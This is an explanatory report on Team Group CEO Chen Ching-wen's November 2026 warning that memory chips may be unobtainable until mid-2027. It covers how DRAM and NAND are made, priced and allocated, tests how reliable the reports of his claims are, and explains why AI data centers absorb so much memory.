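# Team Group's November 2026 warning that money may not buy memory chips

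## How is computer memory made and sold, and where does Team Group fit in?

Team Group is a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and assembles them into memory sticks and drives. On 2 November 2026 its chief executive, Chen Ching-wen, warned investors that until mid-2027 even buyers willing to pay high prices might get no memory. The shortage had already greatly increased chip manufacturers' sales. They sold nearly $200 billion of DRAM, the working memory of computers, in the third quarter of 2026. That was 369% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

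### The kinds of memory

Computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds what the processor is working on. It is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents without power, so manufacturers use it for storage in solid-state drives, memory cards and phones.

DRAM comes in generations, and PCs and servers mostly use DDR4 or its successor DDR5, which is faster, more energy-efficient and stores more data per chip. A DDR5 stick does not work in a DDR4 slot, so the owner of an older machine can't simply switch to DDR5. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Team Group expected DDR5 to pass 90% of the market during 2026, with DDR4 becoming obsolete.

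HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is also DRAM, but its chips are stacked and placed right beside an AI processor. Team Group says HBM takes about three times as much silicon wafer as DDR5. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM.

The units are a common source of confusion. The industry counts the capacity of a chip in gigabits and that of a finished memory stick, or module, in gigabytes, and there are eight bits in a byte. One Team Group product, described in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Team Group*, is a 32-gigabyte module with eight chips of 32 gigabits each. With 16-gigabit chips the same module would need sixteen. Counterpoint put the average price of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 per gigabit, which works out at about $15 per gigabyte, or roughly $490 for the chips in a 32-gigabyte module. (The average mixes HBM and server memory with ordinary PC chips, so it is only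 a rough guide to what a PC module costs to build.)

### From wafer to shop

A memory chip begins on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, in a factory called a fab. Machines build the circuits of many identical chips on each wafer, layer by layer, over months. The chipmaker then tests the chips, cuts them apart and packages them.

Very few companies make memory chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 37.8% of world DRAM revenue, its South Korean rival SK Hynix 28.7% and the American company Micron 20.6%, according to data from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Everyone else shared about 13%. Counterpoint puts the Chinese chipmaker CXMT at 9%, and most of the rest belongs to the Taiwanese companies Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, which concentrate on older types of chip. The NAND flash business is somewhat less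 concentrated. Samsung had 28% of revenue in the same quarter, SK Hynix 19%, Japan's Kioxia 15% and China's YMTC 13%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 권's *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (2026).

How a memory chip reaches a customer depends mostly on the customer's size. Cloud companies and large PC and phone brands deal directly with chipmakers. Chipmakers also assemble modules themselves, and orders from North American cloud companies for one type of server module, the RDIMM, were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026. Smaller device makers, industrial customers, retailers and people who build their own PCs mostly depend on module makers, which buy chips, solder them onto circuit boards, and test, label, pack and sell the finished modules. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025) reports that some large PC brands also sought modules from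 these companies in late 2025, when chipmakers held their supplies flat or cut them.

Module makers are a small part of the memory business. Their combined DRAM revenue grew 59% in 2025 to $21.2 billion, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *59 százalékkal nőtt a globális DRAM-modulpiac* (2026). Counterpoint's growth rate implies that chipmakers sold around $42 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2025 alone, about twice what module makers sold all year. The American company Kingston had 62% of the module market, and the top five companies together had 77%.

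Module makers earn money on assembly, but they also make or lose money on the chips they hold in inventory. *AI搶DRAM！模組市場營收狂飆59% Kingston 穩坐龍頭* (蘇, 2026) describes how this worked in 2025. Kingston had built up ample inventory in 2024 and 2025 and sold it aggressively into retail channels once prices rose in the second half of 2025. ADATA, the second-largest module maker, had cheap chips left over from the previous cycle, which increased its profits when module prices rose.

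### Contract price, spot price and allocation

Large, regular customers pay a contract price, which they agree directly with a chipmaker for a month, a quarter or longer. Contract prices therefore tend to move in steps, when they are renegotiated. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts as pricing power shifts* put the usual quarterly change under traditional agreements at around 10% either way, even when prices elsewhere moved sharply. Some steps are bigger. I-Connect007's *Average PC DRAM Contract Price Jumped Over 20% Sequentially in October* recorded a rise of more than 20% in an earlier upswing, with the average PC module going from $14.50 in September to $17.50 in October after chipmakers finished their fourth-quarter talks with the leading PC brands.

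Some contracts now use what the trade calls post-settlement pricing. The customer takes delivery at an agreed price, and at the end of the term the two sides settle the difference between that price and the market price. If the market price has risen, the customer owes more.

The spot price is what a buyer pays on the open market for chips available immediately. The usual buyers are module makers, smaller device makers, traders, and anyone who needs more chips than their contracts provide. Spot prices can change daily and respond quickly to market sentiment and stock levels. They cover only a small share of the chips sold, so they may be a poor guide to what a cloud company is paying.

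A long-term agreement commits part of a chipmaker's output to one customer for a year or more, which gives both sides some assurance of supply or sales. North American cloud companies signed multi-year agreements in 2026, and TrendForce estimated that price ceilings in such agreements cover nearly half of the volume customers buy. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Mar. 2026* (2026) reports that chipmakers might require PC brands negotiating for future supply in early 2026 to pay in advance.

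When customers order more than a chipmaker can produce, the chipmaker allocates its output among them, and price is only one of the things it considers. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Dec. 2025* (2025) reports that chipmakers served strategic customers with good records first. Some chipmakers cut off particular customers altogether, and those customers had to buy higher-priced modules instead.

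### Why the industry swings between glut and shortage

A new fab takes years to build and equip, and its owner has spent most of the money before it produces its first wafer. It is then usually profitable to run the fab close to full output, except in a deep slump, so chipmakers have little idle capacity when demand jumps. They can produce more bits by moving existing lines to newer manufacturing processes, and TrendForce expected some growth from this in late 2026, but closing a large gap this way is slow. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was nearly five times its level of a year before, but shipments measured in bits grew only about 4%. Counterpoint did not expect the main new fabs to start production until 2028.

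The same delay causes gluts. High prices give every chipmaker a reason to add capacity at about the same time, and the new output can arrive after demand has fallen. Customers make the swings worse by ordering more than they need when they fear a shortage, then ordering very little while they use up their stock.

The 2021 to 2024 cycle began when PC makers stocked up heavily on DRAM because they expected a shortage. By the last quarter of 2021 they had too much, module makers were cutting their spot prices to clear inventory, and TrendForce forecast a fall of up to 5% in contract prices for PC DRAM, in a note that TechPowerUp republished. The slump was much deeper than that forecast suggested. Module makers' revenue fell 28% in 2023, and the consumer market took until the end of that year to work off its stock, according to TrendForce's *Tight Upstream Supply and Restocking Drive 2024 DRAM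 Module Revenue Growth* (2025). By then chipmakers were turning toward HBM and server DDR5, which tightened the supply of other DRAM and pushed prices back up.

Module makers counted on the recovery and were partly wrong. They had been building up stocks since the third quarter of 2023 and held 11 to 17 weeks' worth by the second quarter of 2024, but the expected rebound in phones and laptops did not come. Spot prices of consumer memory fell more than 30% in one quarter, while contract prices did not fall with them, at least through August, according to another TrendForce note on TechPowerUp. Revenue for all of 2024 still rose 7%. This is a reason for some caution about module makers' forecasts in general, since they trade memory for a living and still misjudged demand less than a year ahead.

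TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) argued that long-term agreements reduce large buyers' dependence on the spot market and could make prices less volatile than in past cycles. That is plausible, but the multi-year agreements of 2026 have not yet been through a serious fall in demand, when customers would most want to get out of them.

### Team Group

Team Group was founded in 1997, according to Stock Analysis' *Team Group Inc. (TPE:4967)*, and has its head office in New Taipei City. Its founder and chairman is Dann-Ning Hsia, a retired air force colonel. Chen Ching-wen, also known as Gerry Chen, runs the business. The company's annual report and DIGITIMES's *News tagged Team Group* call him general manager, while Stock Analysis and TechSpot's *TeamGroup warns the memory shortage has not reached its peak yet* (2026) call him chief executive. Both titles refer to the same job,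 since "general manager" is the usual English title for the top executive of a Taiwanese company.

Team Group is a relatively small company, with 452 employees in March 2026 and revenue of NT$20.4 billion in 2025, or about $630 million at the exchange rate of late 2026. Samsung's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than a hundred times Team Group's revenue for all of 2025. DRAM modules brought in 71% of Team Group's sales, and NAND flash products such as solid-state drives, USB sticks and memory cards brought in another 27%. Many of its products are for gamers, under the T-Force brand, and about 70% of sales by value go to the Americas. The company spent NT$83 million on research and development in 2025, about 0.4% of revenue, and its listed projects include cooling, casings and higher-speed modules.

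TrendForce ranked Team Group fourth among DRAM module makers in 2024 and fifth in 2025, behind Kingston, ADATA, Ramaxel and Kimtigo. Kingston is so far ahead that fifth place probably amounts to only about 2% of the market, based on Team Group's own sales figures. Team Group's revenue from DRAM modules fell by 8% in 2025, while the market as a whole grew by 59%. Its total revenue grew only because sales of flash products rose.

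Its customer mix has changed quickly since then. Business customers, including industrial ones, rose from roughly 24% of revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 to 64% in the same period of 2026, while consumers fell from 75% to 35%. TechSpot reported that Chen told investors the company was following demand and had not chosen to abandon consumers.

Team Group buys the memory chips it sells rather than making them. It gets DRAM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and it added Winbond as a supplier in the last quarter of 2025. In 2024 one supplier, which the annual report does not name, provided 64% of the company's purchases. In 2025 the largest two provided 55%, so the dependence has eased a little, but the report still lists reliance on certain suppliers as a risk to production. It also describes long relationships with chipmakers as the way to secure a certain level of supply.

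Chen says the company has dealt with chipmakers under supply agreements for around 30 years, yet by late 2026 its contracts no longer delivered enough chips and it was buying the rest on the spot market at a premium of 30% to 50%. Other module makers were in a similar position, because chipmakers had drastically cut the number of chips they set aside for module makers by the middle of the year, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2026* (2026). Team Group is nevertheless expanding, with a new plant in New Taipei City that should open in the second quarter of 2027 and raise its production capacity by about half, according to Han's *Team Group expands capacity 50% for AI and industrial control* (2026). The company will still need to buy enough chips to use the added capacity.

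## What did Chen say on 2 November 2026, and how well is it documented?

Chen made his forecast on Team Group's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, in which the company had record revenue of NT$10.14 billion and a net profit of NT$3.62 billion (about $111 million). Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, reported four claims from the call:

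- The worst of the shortage runs from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the end of the second quarter of 2027.
- It gets so bad that "even money can't buy goods".
- There is "no downward price trend whatsoever" in 2027.
- Supply and demand balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

Lilly (2026), in the HotHardware article *Apple And Team Group Reveal When The Memory Crisis Will Hit Peak*, reported that Team Group expected prices to keep climbing through early 2027, with some products possibly rising 30% to 40% in a single quarter.

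### What would show each claim to be wrong

The claim about the worst period depends on how the shortage is measured, and the reports of the call don't give a measure. The shortage could be measured in at least three ways: by how fast prices rise, how far spot prices exceed contract prices, or how much of an order suppliers deliver. These could be at their worst at different times. For example, contract prices, which move in steps, could keep rising for a quarter or two after deliveries improve.

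Deliveries are probably the fairest test, since Chen's warning was about whether buyers could get memory chips at all. By that test, he is wrong if module makers and other small buyers are clearly better supplied in spring 2027 than in late 2026. He is also wrong if they are worse supplied in the second half of 2027 than in the first, which nobody can judge until around the end of that year. Chipmakers don't usually publish the share of orders they fill, so most of the evidence will have to come from buyers' statements and the gap between spot and contract prices.

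The reports differ on how strong the second claim was. Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* reported that only some purchasers might be unable to buy goods even if they had the money. TechSpot reported that people would soon be unable to buy anything, even with money to spare. DoNews' *内存短缺加剧* (2026), a short item on a Chinese technology news site, gave a milder version, in which buyers with ample funds would struggle to get enough memory in the short term.

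TechSpot's version is almost certainly too strong. A single sale would disprove it, and as long as a spot market exists, somebody is selling memory to the highest bidder. A very weak version, that contracts no longer deliver everything a buyer ordered, isn't really a forecast, because Team Group was already receiving less than it had ordered when Chen spoke.

The version of Chen's claim worth testing is that a buyer who offers the going spot price, premium included, still can't get the quantity it needs. Chen is wrong if module makers and device makers can reliably cover their shortfalls on the spot market through June 2027, whatever the price. The best evidence for his claim would be manufacturers that stop production lines or turn away orders because they offered the market price for chips and got none. On 2 November Team Group could still buy what it lacked by paying more, so Chen was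 predicting something that had not yet happened to his company.

The third claim, about prices, is a forecast only in Herbst's version, which applies it to 2027. Lilly applied the same words to the present. A brief dip in spot prices should not count against the forecast, but two consecutive quarters of falling contract prices for conventional DRAM during 2027 would, and so would one very large fall. It is less clear whether Chen also meant NAND flash, because the contract prices that Herbst and TechSpot quote from the call are all for DRAM.

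This claim also covers the second half of 2027, when the worst should be over, so Chen seems to expect prices to hold up even after supply starts to improve. He could be right about the worst period and wrong about prices, or the reverse.

The forecast of 30% to 40% rises is easier to check, because contract prices for the first quarter of 2027 will test most of it. Two such quarters in a row would raise a price by 69% to 96%. But the forecast covers only "some products", and only as a possibility, so a jump in the price of one scarce type of chip would satisfy it. A general slowdown in price rises would count against the forecast's general meaning more than its exact wording.

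Supply balance means that output meets the orders buyers place at prevailing prices. Chen gave only an earliest date for it, so his claim fails only if balance comes before July 2028. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to Herbst, which is compatible with what Chen said. The signs of balance would be that chipmakers stop rationing their output, the spot premium disappears, and contract prices level off or fall. Chen would be wrong whether balance came early because factories opened ahead of schedule or because spending on AI data centers collapsed.

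### Where the reports come from

Chen presumably spoke Mandarin on the 2 November call, and the English versions of his words mostly come from one account of it, which the financial site BigGo Finance published. Herbst and TechSpot link to that account, and Tom's Hardware quotes it. Lilly used the same two English phrases, about money and about prices, so he probably relied on it too. Herbst took Chen's remark about unfilled contracts from Tom's Hardware, which had probably taken it from BigGo.

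These four articles therefore count as roughly one source for Chen's exact words. Their agreement is good evidence of what BigGo published, but much weaker evidence that BigGo translated Chen accurately. Some of the emphasis, such as the word "whatsoever", may be the translator's.

Han, who reports from Taipei for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, provides a check on the dates. In an article of 4 November, Han also reports that Team Group expects the shortage to peak between the fourth quarter of 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. The article includes remarks by the chairman, Dann-Ning Hsia, who called 2026 a pivotal year for the company's finances and strategy. The articles by Herbst and TechSpot do not include these remarks, so Han probably had access to the company and did not depend on BigGo.

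DoNews published its item late on 3 November, before Tom's Hardware's article. It gives the same dates as Herbst for the worst period and the return to balance. It is weaker evidence than Han's report because it cites no source beyond the call and, according to the site's disclaimer, was written by an AI model. It also describes the worst period as a peak in demand, which isn't the same as a peak in the shortage.

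DoNews adds that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had already sold all the DRAM they could make in 2027. That may be right, but Herbst reported that SK Hynix's long-term agreements covered more than half of its capacity for that year, so shorter contracts or informal commitments would have to cover the rest.

The company's own material would be better evidence than any of these reports. Companies listed in Taiwan post material from their investor conferences on the Market Observation Post System, the official disclosure site, where Team Group's stock code is 4967. Slides could confirm the dates and figures, but confirming Chen's two most quoted phrases would require a recording or transcript, since executives often say such things when answering questions.

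The original Chinese of "even money can't buy goods" is therefore uncertain. The English reads like a literal translation of 有錢也買不到貨, a natural way to describe a severe shortage in Chinese. The same words appear in quotation marks, in simplified characters, in 金融界's *十铨科技CEO陈庆文预计内存芯片短缺2026年底起恶化至2027年底，部分采购方或面临有钱买不到货* (2026), an item on a Chinese finance site. But they look like a translation back from English, because the rest of the item closely follows Tom's Hardware, including its unusual date for the end of the worst period.

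### Mid-2027 or the end of 2027?

Tom's Hardware reported that Chen expected the shortage to get worse until the end of 2027. Most other reports have the worst period ending six months earlier.

| Report | Published in November 2026 | End of the worst period | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNews | 3 | Second quarter of 2027 | The call, through an AI model |
| Lilly | 3 | End of June 2027 | Probably BigGo |
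| Han | 4 | Second quarter of 2027 | Own reporting from Taipei |
| TechSpot | 4 | End of June 2027 | BigGo |
| Tom's Hardware | 4 | End of December 2027 | BigGo |
| 金融界 | 5 | End of December 2027 | Probably Tom's Hardware |
| Herbst | 10 | End of June 2027 | BigGo |

The earlier date is almost certainly right. Herbst explicitly credits it to BigGo, and TechSpot, which links to the same BigGo account, gives the same date. Tom's Hardware also worked from that account, so its reporter most likely made a mistake, perhaps when shortening "the end of the second quarter of 2027". Herbst quoted from the Tom's Hardware article but still used the earlier date. Han's separate report from Taipei makes a mistake by BigGo unlikely.

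The item from 金融界 adds almost nothing in favor of the later date. According to a note at its end, an AI model produced it from third-party data, and it gives the same date as Tom's Hardware and the same qualification that only some purchasers might be affected. It also misdescribes the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip whose price Chen cited as a 16-gigabyte one. It appears to attribute to Chen a claim that affordable memory may not become easier to get until 2029, while high-end chips stay scarce. Herbst and TechSpot report nothing of the kind, so it is safer not to treat this claim as part of his forecast.

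Both dates had been published before the call, but they referred to different events. In August 2026, 三立新聞網's *記憶體每股配8.6元的它 8月17日除息*, a Taiwanese news item about Team Group's dividend, cited a forecast by the research firm TrendForce. The firm expected the shortage to be most severe in the first half of 2027 and thought the gap between supply and demand might last until the end of that year. Combining these two predictions would produce something close to Tom's Hardware's version.

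TrendForce, the best-known research firm in Chen's industry, had picked the first half of 2027 three months earlier. Chen may have reached the same view from his own dealings with chipmakers, or he may have been repeating the forecast, so their agreement is not strong evidence that the date is right.

The six-month difference affects how early a company should buy memory. If supply keeps getting worse until December 2027, a PC maker should probably secure chips for that whole year as early as it can. If the worst ends in June, it might reasonably leave some purchases for later, although Chen forecasts that the shortage would last at least another year after that.

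### How Team Group's forecast moved during 2026

The November warning was the latest of several from Team Group that year. Han's *AI server demand locks up memory supply through 2027* reports that in late April the company expected demand for AI servers to keep memory supply tight through 2027, and noted that long-term agreements had already committed a large share of chipmakers' capacity. At that point it expected prices only to hold firm.

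In early August the company reported that its second-quarter profit had grown more than 200-fold, and it again expected the DRAM shortage to last through 2027 (Han, 2026, *Team Group 2Q26 profit surges more than 200-fold*). The forecast end date had not changed since April.

Chen's language became stronger in September. On the 11th he told reporters that prices were still rising and that he expected them to keep rising. 林 (2026), in *記憶體漲價趨勢不會停 十銓：這次真的不一樣*, an article for Taiwan's Liberty Times, quotes him as saying 「這一次真的不一樣」 ("this time is really different"). Investors tend to distrust that phrase, because people have also used it to explain why a boom would not end. The company had just reported August revenue of NT$3.51 billion, 38% more than in July and almost four times the figure of a year before. A few days later Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends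 into 2027*, reported that the imbalance between supply and demand would get worse in 2027 as chipmakers signed more long-term agreements.

By November, Team Group was forecasting quarterly increases of up to 40% for some products, and Chen did not expect a balanced market before the second half of 2028. That is a delay of at least six months from the end of 2027, and it emerged in the three months after the August forecast.

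Both forecasts put the earliest possible end of the shortage about 20 months away, which meant the end of 2027 when forecast at the end of April and the start of July 2028 when forecast on 2 November.

One weakness of this comparison is that "through 2027" may not have meant that the shortage would end then. Chipmakers and their customers spent much of 2026 negotiating supply for 2027, so the company may have been describing only the period it had information about. In that case, the November forecast extended the earlier ones by six months or more without contradicting them.

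A forecast can also move this way for good reasons. Each new long-term agreement takes chips away from buyers such as Team Group, and Chen could not have known in April how many agreements chipmakers would sign by November. Still, the pattern suggests that the company does not know precisely when the shortage will end. A simpler explanation fits its forecasts about equally well, which is that the market is very tight and nobody at Team Group can see relief within the next year and a half. A buyer who needs a date for planning should probably treat the second half of 2028 as a rough estimate that could move again.

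## What have memory prices done before and since the warning?

Team Group gave investors figures to go with Chen's claim that there is "no downward price trend". By those figures, which Herbst reported, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $48 under contract in September 2026, up from $8.70 the previous October. The price therefore grew to about 5.5 times its starting level in eleven months, an average rise of 17% a month.

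Those figures stop in September. Price data from the last months of 2026 can't settle Chen's claim, which is about 2027, but they show that some memory prices were already falling when he spoke. DRAM contract prices were still rising in November, though much more slowly than before. The contract price of one common type of NAND flash fell that month, and spot prices of both DRAM and NAND were falling.

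### What the rise means for one module

A 16-gigabyte module needs eight 16-gigabit chips, which cost about $70 at the October 2025 price and $384 at the September 2026 price. A PC maker that fits two such modules in a machine would have paid $139 for the chips at the earlier price and $768 at the later one.

The second figure is far above the $490 or so that the same 32 gigabytes would cost at Counterpoint's average DRAM price. The gap is probably partly because large customers buy much of the world's DRAM under agreements that cap the price.

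Some shoppers paid even less. In early November, shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, still had only one model of kit with two 16-gigabyte modules for under ¥60,000, according to 佐藤 (2026), in *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に*. That is around $400 at the exchange rates of recent years, or about half of what sixteen chips cost at September's contract price. The seller had presumably bought the memory months earlier. A kit of two 64-gigabyte modules had risen again to ¥550,000, more than twice as much per gigabyte.

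### Contract prices through 2026

Prices rose fastest at the start of the year. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the firm's forecast for first-quarter price increases from 55–60% to 90–95% for conventional DRAM, and from 33–38% to 55–60% for NAND flash. TrendForce expected PC DRAM prices to more than double that quarter and server and phone DRAM prices to rise by around 90%, all record increases.

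A doubling in the first quarter explains only part of the 5.5-fold increase Team Group cited. The price must have risen about 2.8-fold over the rest of the period, the end of 2025 and the second and third quarters of 2026. The pace had slowed by the third quarter, when chipmakers' DRAM revenue grew 24.5% from the previous quarter, according to Evertiq. Most of that growth probably came from price, because shipments had barely risen in a year.

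Counterpoint's data, reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, allow a rough check on Team Group's figures. If revenue grew 369% in a year on 4% more shipments, the average price per bit rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. The two results are reasonably close, given that this average covers all DRAM rather than one PC chip.

DDR4 also became much more expensive. 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026) gives figures from TrendForce's price service DRAMeXchange, which put the contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip at $26 in September and $27.50 in October. The chip cost $2.90 when DRAMeXchange began tracking it in June 2016. The price of PC DRAM rose in November for the eighth month in a row and set another record. But the increase was smaller because PC demand was weak, according to the South Korean business daily 이데일리's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026).

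TrendForce's forecasts show the same slowdown continuing into 2027. The table gives the expected change in contract prices from one quarter to the next.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | Up 90–95% | Up 55–60% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Up 10–15% | Up 8–13% |
| First quarter of 2027 | Up 5–10% | Level to down 5% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | Up 3–8% | Down for all products |
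| Third quarter of 2027 | Level to up 5% | No separate figure |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | Level to up 5% | No separate figure |

TrendForce presented the DRAM figures from late 2026 onward in Seoul on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). In the same article, Counterpoint forecast smaller increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices around the middle of that year.

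Samsung's customers may be paying more than these averages suggest. Samsung was raising its DRAM prices by around 20% in the fourth quarter, with the largest increases for HBM and server DRAM, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026). It was the company's fourth quarterly increase in a row. But TrendForce's news desk, which works separately from the firm's researchers, took the figure from the Korean newspaper ETNews. The figure also includes HBM, which the forecast for conventional DRAM leaves out.

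TrendForce has revised its price forecasts heavily in both directions. It raised its estimate of the increase in DRAM prices for the first quarter of 2026 by 35 percentage points. Its estimate for NAND in the fourth quarter started at 15–20%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), but was about seven points lower by late November. A seven-point cut to the DRAM forecast for the first quarter of 2027 would leave prices roughly level.

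### Falling, rising more slowly, or level

A slower rise in memory prices still makes memory more expensive, though reports often treat it as a fall. If the price rises 60% in one quarter and 10% in the next, buyers pay 10% more in the second quarter than in the first. If the next change is 0%, they keep paying that higher price.

TrendForce forecasts that DRAM prices will rise more slowly and then nearly level off. If the $48 chip follows the forecast for conventional DRAM from September 2026 on, it would cost between $57 and $72 by the end of 2027, and the chips in a 16-gigabyte module would cost between $457 and $578. So Chen could be right that prices will not fall in 2027, even if DRAM prices have almost stopped rising by the summer.

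He forecast that prices of some products might rise 30% to 40% in a single quarter. The market as a whole looks much less likely to rise that fast. By TrendForce's numbers, conventional DRAM prices would rise only 8% to 31% over the whole of 2027.

Annual figures can hide a slowdown like this. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion, according to *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026). Part of that growth would come from price increases during 2026. For example, if a price is 100, 120, 140 and 160 in the four quarters of one year and stays at 160 throughout the next, its average is still 23% higher in the second year.

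Prices of different NAND products moved in different directions. The contract price of a 128-gigabit MLC chip, an older type of NAND used in memory cards and USB drives, stayed at $30.61 in October. In November it fell 8% to $28.20, its first fall in 23 months, according to 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). SLC, a more durable type of NAND, rose 5–10% in October on demand from makers of cars, industrial equipment and satellites. TrendForce still expected NAND contract prices as a whole to rise in the fourth quarter.

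A broader fall in prices seems likely in 2027. Chinese cloud companies began cutting their 2027 orders for data-center SSDs in the middle of the fourth quarter, because they were short of AI processors and already had plenty of stock. As 권 reported, these cuts were larger than the extra orders from North American companies, and TrendForce expected NAND output to grow 25–30% in 2027. Some Chinese companies also reduced their orders for server DRAM, but North American buyers quickly took that supply.

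If Chen meant NAND as well as DRAM, his claim about 2027 therefore conflicts with TrendForce's forecast. There was already some reason to doubt it when he made it. Three days after the call, Han (2026) reported in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* that suppliers thought NAND prices could no longer rise, after about 18 months of gains.

### Spot prices fell while DRAM contract prices rose

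Spot prices of DRAM and NAND weakened in November. By the middle of the month, sellers were cutting prices to clear stock, while buyers waited in case prices fell further, according to 서 (2026), in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*. DDR4 was the weakest part of the DRAM market. DDR5 prices held up a little longer. On 17 November, the average DDR5 spot price was unchanged from the day before, while DDR4 slipped, according to 东方财富网's *机构：DDR5 16Gb (2Gx8) 4800/5600现货均价较上日持平* (2026).

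Ten days later both were falling. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) gave DRAMeXchange's averages for 27 November as $60.33 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, down 0.7% from the previous reading, and $42.71 for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, down 1.0%. The declines are small, and both chips still cost more on the spot market than under the latest published contract prices.

NAND prices fell much more. 서 (2026) reported on 20 November in *낸드플래시 가격 20% 내려, 내년 1분기부터 계약가격도 하락 전망* that spot prices had recently dropped by more than 20%. Three days later, DRAMeXchange's price for a 512-gigabit NAND wafer was $13.79, down 3.2% from the previous reading.

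The table shows the direction of the latest figures for each kind of memory.

| Kind of memory | Contract price | Spot price |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 for PCs | Slower rise, on TrendForce's forecast | Slight fall |
| DDR4 for PCs | Slower rise | Slight fall |
| Server DRAM | Slower rise than in early 2026 | No figure |
| MLC NAND | Fall | No figure |
| NAND as a whole | Slower rise, on TrendForce's forecast | Steep fall |

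NAND spot prices fell first, and the contract price of MLC followed. DRAM might do the same, but 이데일리 reported that the contract price of PC DRAM still rose in November, despite the weak spot market that 서 described. In early December, TrendForce relayed the report that Samsung was raising its DRAM prices again.

The price weakness in November is also some evidence against Chen's warning that money may not buy memory, because sellers with excess stock will presumably sell it to buyers who can pay. But most of the weakness was in DDR4, and traders' surplus of these older chips is little help to a company that needs DDR5.

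Price rises can slow even when supply is not improving, for example, if PC makers stop accepting higher prices because their own customers have stopped buying. In late October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that price growth had slowed sharply while the shortage was getting worse. Industry sources told Han they expected supply from the leading chipmakers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the following two to three quarters.

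### How the trackers collect prices, and what they miss

TrendForce surveys chipmakers and their customers, and DRAMeXchange publishes average prices for a few standard chips. It publishes contract averages monthly and spot averages every trading day. TrendForce also uses what it learns to make quarterly forecasts for whole categories, such as conventional DRAM. A headline about "the DRAM price" could refer to any of these.

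The standard chips don't always represent what most buyers use. The 8-gigabit DDR4 chip has a long price record, but DDR5 was replacing DDR4 in 2026. MLC doesn't represent NAND as a whole well either, because data centers mostly buy other types. The 8% fall in November is therefore a poor guide to what a cloud company pays for an SSD.

A monthly average price can also be based on few large deals. 财联社 reported that some chipmakers asked for increases of 15–20% in talks over fourth-quarter prices, and that customers resisted so strongly that big orders stalled. TrendForce still expected PC DRAM prices to rise 13–18% over the quarter.

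Two buyers of the same chip in the same month may pay very different prices. TechInsights' *Memory Pricing Report April 2026* (2026) warns that results vary meaningfully with a contract's timing and structure, including long-term agreements. A cloud company with a price ceiling might pay less than the published average, while a customer on post-settlement pricing doesn't know its final price until the term ends.

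A price average doesn't count the chips a buyer failed to get, which is its most important gap for judging Chen's warning. Suppose a module maker orders 100,000 chips at $48 and receives 60,000. The price is still $48. Rising prices are therefore only indirect evidence of a shortage, and falling prices don't rule one out. MLC NAND got cheaper in November partly because customers could not get the quantities they needed and switched to other types, according to 이데일리.

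## Why do AI data centers leave less memory for everyone else?

AI data centers need a lot of memory, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes three to four times as much silicon wafer per bit as the DDR5 in a PC. Chipmakers produce HBM and standard DRAM on the same lines, according to S&P Global (2026), so a wafer used for HBM can't be used for PC memory. AI servers also contain a lot of conventional DRAM and flash, and cloud companies kept buying all of these types of memory while prices rose several-fold. In 2026, HBM and server modules made up about half of the world's DRAM output, measured in bits.

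### Why AI needs memory close to the processor

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learned during training. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte if each weight takes one byte. The model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, the processor has to read all the weights that token requires from memory, and it sits idle if they arrive too slowly.

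The conversation itself also takes up memory. The model stores a set of numbers for every token so far to avoid processing the whole text again at each step. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes each, for a total of about 0.33 megabytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore needs about 33 gigabytes, and each user's conversation needs its own space.

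Many newer models store context in less memory, but AI agents process much longer texts than a typical chatbot did in 2024. TrendForce's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* (2026) lists large models and long inputs as reasons AI systems need so much DRAM.

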